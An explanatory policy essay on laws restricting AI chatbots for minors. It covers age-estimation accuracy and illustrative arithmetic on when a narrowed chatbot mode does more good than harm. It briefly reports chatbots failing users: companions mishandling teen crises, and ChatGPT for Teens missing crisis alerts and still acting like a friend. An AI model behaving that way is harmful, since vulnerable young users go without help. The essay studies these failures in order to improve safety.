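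Neither case decided whether a language model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company could still argue that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. The parties settled before an appeal court ruled on the question. If courts decide that generated text has less protection, legislators will find it easier to restrict open chat than authored menus.

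Supporters say their laws can survive a challenge. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), Janet Kelly of the campaign group Alliance for a Better Future said the GUARD Act would "preserve constitutional freedoms". Supporters' best argument is that these laws mostly govern how a product behaves, not which ideas a child may encounter. A chatbot in New York can still explain sadness to a 14-year-old, as long as it doesn't claim to feel sad.

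This argument is convincing for a ban on chatbots pretending to be human, which resembles ordinary consumer protection against deception. It is less convincing for the ban on personal opinions, because a chatbot telling a pupil that one poem is better than another is hard to call a product defect.

Supporters also argue against waiting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, as saying that legislators must act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. But states don't always need a new definition to act. Levy reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws, which apply to deceptive products whether or not anyone calls them companions. Such lawsuits usually come after the harm, though, and they give designers much less guidance on what to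 build.

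## When does a narrow mode do more good than harm?

Most of these laws leave companies to decide how far to narrow their chatbots. The right choice depends on who ends up in the narrow mode, where users go if they dislike it, and how much good the open mode was doing. Simple arithmetic can combine these factors, but most of the numbers don't exist yet. Invented numbers below are labeled "illustrative".

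### How does a service guess someone's age?

The cheapest way to find out a user's age is to ask, but children can lie. Checking a passport works much better, but many teenagers don't have one and many adults don't want to show one to a chatbot company. Services can instead estimate age from a user's face or behaviour.

For a facial estimate, the user takes a selfie and a model estimates their age. The estimate is typically off by two or three years, so a careful service leaves a buffer around its age limit. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which the Australian government funded, gives the example of an over-18s service that accepts anyone who seems to be 21 or older, refuses anyone who seems to be under 15, and requires a second check for everyone in between.

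The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such programs on official photographs. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 programs. Each program passes people who look at least as old as a chosen "challenge age" and sends the rest to another check. The table shows results for one of the better programs, from the French company Idemia, with an age limit of 18.

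| Challenge age | Minors passed | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | Under 0.1% | 25.0% |

Mistakes account for little of the last column. The calculation counts each year of age from 18 to 71 equally, and seven of those 54 years fall below 25, so even a perfect program with a challenge age of 25 would stop 13 per cent of adults. A chatbot with many users in their early twenties would stop a far larger share of its adults.

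With a challenge age of 25, Idemia's program passed 2.4 per cent of 17-year-olds, while the weakest program passed 52 per cent. Error rates also vary between groups. One program from Innovatrics passed 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but 2 per cent of boys the same age born there. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that such gaps were narrowing by May 2026, when the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7 per cent. NIST doesn't test the programs against make-up or disguises, so a 15-year-old who uses them may be more likely to pass than these figures suggest.

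An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce if the service sets no buffer. The Australian trial reports how often systems from six providers judged young people to be 16 or over:

| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |

These figures leave out two providers that did consistently badly. The trial's text also gives lower refusal rates for 16- and 17-year-olds (8.5 and 2.6 per cent) than its table does (13.9 and 8.7). Its headline finding, that age estimation "can be done", is fair only for services that use a buffer and a second check. Regulators are now also interested in the age of 16, the subject of Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026).

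### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT estimates a user's age without a photograph, from signals such as general topics, the times of day when the account is used and how long it has existed. If these suggest that the user is a minor, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens. An adult moved there can leave by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days.

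The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2026 that the system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that could be 12 million young people. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that none of the test accounts it had registered as adults switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts have short and unusual histories, so the system may do better with real teenagers.

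A miss rate means little without the rate at which adults are wrongly flagged as minors, because a company could catch every minor by treating all its users as children. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many adults it flags. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that the system should also help the company "treat adults like adults", but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who object to giving more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

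### Two million minors among twenty million users

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors. Its age check catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. These figures are illustrative, though the 10 per cent of minors it misses is close to the rate reported for ChatGPT.

| | Narrow mode | Open mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1.8 million | 0.2 million |
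| Adults | 0.9 million | 17.1 million |

The check correctly identifies 95 per cent of adults, but adults still make up a third of the people in the "children's" mode because they outnumber minors nine to one. A stricter setting might catch 95 per cent of minors and wrongly flag 10 per cent of adults as minors (these figures are also illustrative). It would protect another 100,000 minors and restrict another 900,000 adults.

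A second age check lets some adults leave the narrow mode, but those without identity documents may have to stay in it. Which minors are missed depends on how age is checked. Facial software mostly misses 17-year-olds, who may need the narrow mode least, while a system that trusts the birth date on an account misses children of any age who lied. New York's default applies the children's rules to anyone whose age a company hasn't checked, which stops children from avoiding the rules by lying about their birth date but restricts many more adults.

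### Age doesn't identify need

A perfect age check would still leave distressed adults in the open mode, and it would restrict every teenager who has plenty of friends and uses a chatbot for chemistry homework. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the 18 million adults were in acute distress, that would be 540,000 people. A check that wrongly put 5 per cent of adults in the narrow mode would move 27,000 of them there and leave 513,000 in the open mode.

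A provider can place people in other ways.

| Who or what decides | Whom it finds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user | People who want limits | People who don't see a problem |
| A parent | Children whose parents use the settings | Children whose parents don't, or who borrow a phone |
| A clinician | Patients with a known condition | Anyone not in care |
| Signs in the conversation | People who say something recognisable | People who hint or hide |

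Letting people choose whether to use a narrow mode respects them most. It suits older and disabled adults, because some may find a menu helpful and others may find it insulting. It works badly for someone whose judgement is the problem, such as a person who talks to an AI companion until four every morning. One remedy is to let people set a limit while they are well and make them wait a day before lifting it.

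Parents know things that software can't detect, such as that their 15-year-old has just left hospital. Ambrose argues that a device setting for children would also let chatbot companies avoid collecting more personal information. That is an advantage over age checks that use selfies or identity documents.

Clinical referral is the most precise method but reaches the fewest people. A therapist could set up a guided dialogue for one patient to use between appointments and change it as the patient improves. Referral can't help the many people who turn to a chatbot because they have no therapist.

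Using signs in the conversation to decide who gets a narrow mode doesn't work reliably yet, though it would respond to need whatever the user's age. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, failed to send alerts in tests. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test in which someone posing as a 13-year-old talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Another tester wrote of making "a plan to end it", and no alert came in half an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It suggests that the system gives more weight to an account's history than to the severity of a message, which would cause it to miss someone whose first message is the dangerous one.

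Even a system that reliably detects distress shouldn't simply switch people to a menu. Someone who has just said they want to die, and then finds the text box gone, may conclude that they shouldn't have been honest. It would be better to keep the conversation open and offer more help, such as a person to talk to.

### How many users can a provider afford to lose?

A narrow mode protects only the people who stay in it. Suppose that over a year, serious harms per 100,000 users number 10 in the open mode, 1 in the narrow mode and 30 on the service that unhappy users move to. These rates are illustrative. If a share *d* of users leaves, the harms after narrowing are

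(1 − d) × 1 + d × 30 = 1 + 29d

Narrowing reduces harm as long as this is below 10:

1 + 29d < 10, so d < 9/29 ≈ 31%

If 10 per cent of users leave, total harms fall from 10 to 3.9. If 40 per cent leave, total harms rise to 12.6, but the provider's own figures will still look excellent because the extra harm happens on another company's service.

The open mode may also prevent some harms, for instance when a teenager tells it about abuse and it persuades them to call a helpline. Suppose it prevents 4 per 100,000 that the narrow mode would not (also illustrative). After narrowing, those 4 harms happen as well, so

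1 + 29d + 4 < 10, so d < 5/29 ≈ 17%

This assumes that the other service doesn't prevent them either. If it did, the limit would be 20 per cent. The result depends heavily on how bad the other service is:

| Harms per 100,000 elsewhere (illustrative) | Limit on *d*, if open mode prevents nothing | Limit on *d*, if it prevents 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64% | 36% |
| 30 | 31% | 17% |
| 60 | 15% | 8% |

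If users leave a narrowed chat service for one that is safer than the original open mode and prevents just as much harm, their leaving is not a reason against narrowing.

Nobody has measured these inputs for any chatbot. Benchmarks report the share of test prompts that draw a bad reply, not the number of users who come to harm. Researchers have collected stories of teenagers whom a chatbot helped, but they have not counted the harms prevented. For *d*, the nearest evidence is the browsing study of adults and pornography, in which most of the blocked use continued by other means. *Uneven age check enforcement has warped UK's online adult content market* (Burt, 2026) reports a similar claim about Britain from Aylo, Pornhub's owner, which has a financial interest because it loses money when users go to sites without age checks.

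The formula also assigns everyone the same risk, which is probably its worst simplification. The most attached users may be the most likely both to leave and to come to harm. If 10 per cent of users leave and their risk elsewhere is an illustrative 90 per 100,000, three times the average, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 9.9 per 100,000. Almost all of the benefit is then lost.

Narrowing can also harm adults who are wrongly placed in the narrow mode. If 10 per cent of minors leave and 4 prevented harms per 100,000 are lost, narrowing reduces net harm by 2.1 per 100,000, or about 38 harms among the 1.8 million minors. Suppose, for illustration, that for the average adult the open mode causes 2 harms per 100,000 and prevents 4, while the narrow mode causes 1 and prevents none. Misplaced adults then suffer 3 extra harms per 100,000, or 27 among 0.9 million. That cancels about 70 per cent of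 the gain for minors, so a good appeals process could improve safety as much as a better narrow mode.

### A toy for five-year-olds

The case for a narrow mode is strong for toys. Deciding where to apply it is easy because the product is for small children, and adults lose nothing if the toy says less. A five-year-old can't download a less restricted alternative. Parents could buy a more talkative toy, but those who know what Kumma said may prefer the limited one.

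The benefits of open conversation also look small at this age. In the smart-speaker trial, people had written all of the speaker's replies, and children understood the story about as well as those questioned by an adult. A toy could therefore let children say anything but answer only with replies written by people. Its makers should focus mostly on what the toy says when no written reply fits, and on what happens when a child says that someone is hurting them. They should also store as little of the child's speech as possible, since small children will readily tell a toy where they live.

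### A companion app for 16-year-olds

This is the hardest case. Facial software can't reliably tell a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old. Many users are attached to their characters and can look for them elsewhere, and some get real comfort from them. If the app offers only a menu, *d* could be high, and the people who leave may be the ones its makers should worry about most.

The provider has some control over where users go. It could withdraw the characters and offer an open general assistant in the same app, with no persona or claims of affection. In Brewster's tests, general assistants handled adolescent health crises far better than companions did. If, for illustration, the rate of harm were 5 per 100,000 with the assistant and 10 per 100,000 with a companion, every user who switched to the assistant would be safer, so the provider would want more people to switch.

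Some teenagers would still leave the assistant for another companion. But users could still ask it for help, and it removes the part that does worst in tests. On present evidence, the assistant seems better than a full companion or a menu, as long as the provider phases out the characters with enough warning.

### A support line for adults in distress

Everyone who contacts a support line has already shown that they need help, so the provider doesn't have to guess who is vulnerable. The open mode's benefits matter more here than in the other cases, and a person who gives up may not try another service.

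Suppose that per 100,000 callers, an open chatbot causes 10 serious harms and prevents 40, while a guided one causes 2 and prevents 35 (illustrative). The guided version is better, with a net 33 prevented against 30. If the people who leave it get no help elsewhere, its advantage disappears once

(1 − d) × 33 = 30, so d = 3/33 ≈ 9%

A rigid format on a support line therefore does more good than harm only if very few people leave because of it. The gap in completion between ChatMind and ChatGPT was more than twice this limit, though differences in how the two groups recorded sessions may explain part of it.

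A sensible design would divide the work much as the second Woebot did, and use only text written by people for anything about suicide, medication or emergency services. Users should be able to reach a person at every step. A provider that can't staff the line should say so on the first screen, so that users know this before they confide something painful to a program that can offer only basic help, such as a breathing exercise.

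### Narrowing less

A provider can also restrict some subjects and leave the rest open, as ChatGPT for Teens does. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version that uses no romantic language, implies no feelings and has a study mode on a timer. Limits on how a chatbot talks are promising because they are meant to reduce attachment without stopping a teenager from asking about contraception or grief.

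Narrow modes are also hard to enforce through instructions to a model. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. It also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary. Students could leave the study hours their parents had set by deleting "@study" from the start of a message, or they could press "Show me the answer". If a child can remove a limit this easily, the provider should describe it to parents as a suggestion.

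Limits on memory are easier to enforce, since code can withhold old conversations from the model. The provider could keep facts that help with schoolwork and discard personal disclosures after each session. But a teenager who mentioned self-harm on Monday would then have to explain it again on Thursday.

A provider could also widen access as children get older. For example, it might offer pre-written replies to under-8s, guided dialogue from 8 to 12, an assistant that doesn't play characters from 13, and more memory from 16. This fits how children develop better than one sharp change at 18. But in the Australian trial, estimates for 15-year-olds at the 16+ gate were off by three years on average, so facial age estimation would often put a child in the wrong band. Narrow age bands therefore need a birth date that a parent has confirmed. Without one, the technology supports only about two or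 three broad bands.

### What to measure before and after

A provider should collect the same measurements in both periods, and begin early enough to know what is normal:

- the share of minors caught and of adults wrongly flagged, on accounts whose ages it has confirmed in some other way, with separate figures by sex and ethnicity
- the quality of replies to the same prompts and long conversations, on the same kinds of accounts
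- how many test disclosures of danger lead to a person, and how quickly
- how many messages get a fallback or a refusal, and what those users do next
- how many users leave, where they go, and how many return with a new birth date
- how many adults appeal, and how many abandon the appeal
- sleep, mood, schoolwork and time with friends, some months later.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's before-and-after assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is a good model for the second item. It shows how the replies changed, but not which part of the update changed them or whether any teenager was better off. For the last item, the provider needs a comparison group, which it could get by releasing the change to groups of users in random order.

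Serious harms are too rare to be the only test of a narrow mode. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 per 100,000 to 1, a provider would need roughly 106,000 users in each group, which a large company could manage. But after accounting for displacement and lost help, the rate in the illustration fell only from 10 to 7.9. Detecting that would take about 3.2 million users in each group, more than all the minors on the service. The provider will have to rely on more common events, such as missed disclosures and abandoned conversations, and decide before the launch which results would make it reverse the change.
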